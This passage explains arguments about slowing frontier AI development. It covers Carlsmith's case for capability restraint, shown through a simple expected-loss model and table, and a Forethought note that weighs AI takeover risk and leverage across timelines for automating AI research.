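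- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

In the simple model, safety progress corresponds to k, risk evaluation to knowing r and k, and capability restraint to being able to choose T. Restraint helps when developers need more time to make the next generation safe than competition would allow. AI systems can do much of the alignment research, but they also need time to do it. Carlsmith says that people who oppose restraint but admit that developers could need this extra time are in effect saying that "our plan is to die" in those situations.

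He puts particular weight on the option to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. An extension of the simple model shows why. In this version, the starting risk is equally likely to be 2% or 40%, while k and m remain at 0.3 and 0.01.

| What people can do | Average expected loss |
|---|---|
| Launch at once, because they have no way to wait | 21% |
| Wait, but without finding out which risk they face | 9.5% |
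| Find out the risk, then launch at once or wait 8.3 years | 6.8% |

The ability to wait more than halves the loss, and good risk evaluation then cuts it by over a quarter. Without the ability to wait, evaluation would not help here, because people would learn that the risk was 40% and have to launch anyway. This is an argument for preparing to slow down, even for those who think they probably won't need to.

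Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would use a lot of restraint as it approached very powerful AI. Whether the real world can do this well is a harder question. Frontier AI needs large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which governments can control. Research on algorithms is much harder to monitor, and as algorithms improve, any chips that escape control become more dangerous. An agreement that only stops progress is also simpler than one that lets it resume. To approve a new system as safe, countries might need to evaluate it jointly, which would be difficult without revealing valuable algorithms to each other.

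He also thinks restraint could do more harm than good. He mainly worries that an international regime would concentrate power over AI in a few hands and that democracies would unwisely give up ground to authoritarian states. He still favours trying hard to build the ability to slow down. Bostrom's formulas include neither of these dangers, and in them a longer wait never makes a launch more dangerous.

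### Probability and leverage

Someone who can't influence when superintelligence arrives still has to decide which arrival date to prepare for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note its publisher calls rough, treats the value of preparing for a timeline as the timeline's probability multiplied by its leverage. Leverage here means how much good a given action would do if that timeline turned out to be correct.

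Forethought compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It also distinguishes two kinds of benefit:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in that future × chance of avoiding a takeover

By its estimates, a future without a takeover is worth 30 to 50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition could leave a few people with extreme power. The 2035 future is also worth 55 to 90% more than one in which automation comes in 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence by then. Removing a percentage point of takeover risk therefore does the most good in the 2035 scenario.

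For example, a researcher might be able to lower the risk of takeover by 1.2 percentage points if automation comes in 2027 and by 1 point if it comes in 2035. If the later future is worth 1.4 times as much, her leverage is 1.2 for 2027 and 1.4 for 2035. But if she gives 2027 a 50% chance and 2035 a 30% chance, multiplying leverage by probability gives 0.6 and 0.42, so she should prepare for 2027. METR's findings at Anthropic might lead her to raise the probability of 2027, but they would give her no reason to raise her leverage for that year, which if anything has fallen since January because less time remains to act.

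Which timelines offer the most leverage also depends on a person's skills and resources. Forethought thinks people who can start work on takeover risk immediately may have the most leverage on short timelines, while donors have more on somewhat longer ones, because new projects need time to absorb money. For work on improving the future once people have avoided a takeover, it favours timelines of more than ten years, because people are more likely to avoid one on those timelines.

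These estimates don't directly measure the benefits of a deliberate delay. Forethought expects a slower and safer transition in 2035 partly because a late date would mean that AI is hard to improve. If governments postponed an easy breakthrough from 2027 to 2035, it would still be easy in 2035, and the transition could be just as fast. Society would have eight more years to prepare, but it would not get the other advantages of naturally slow progress.
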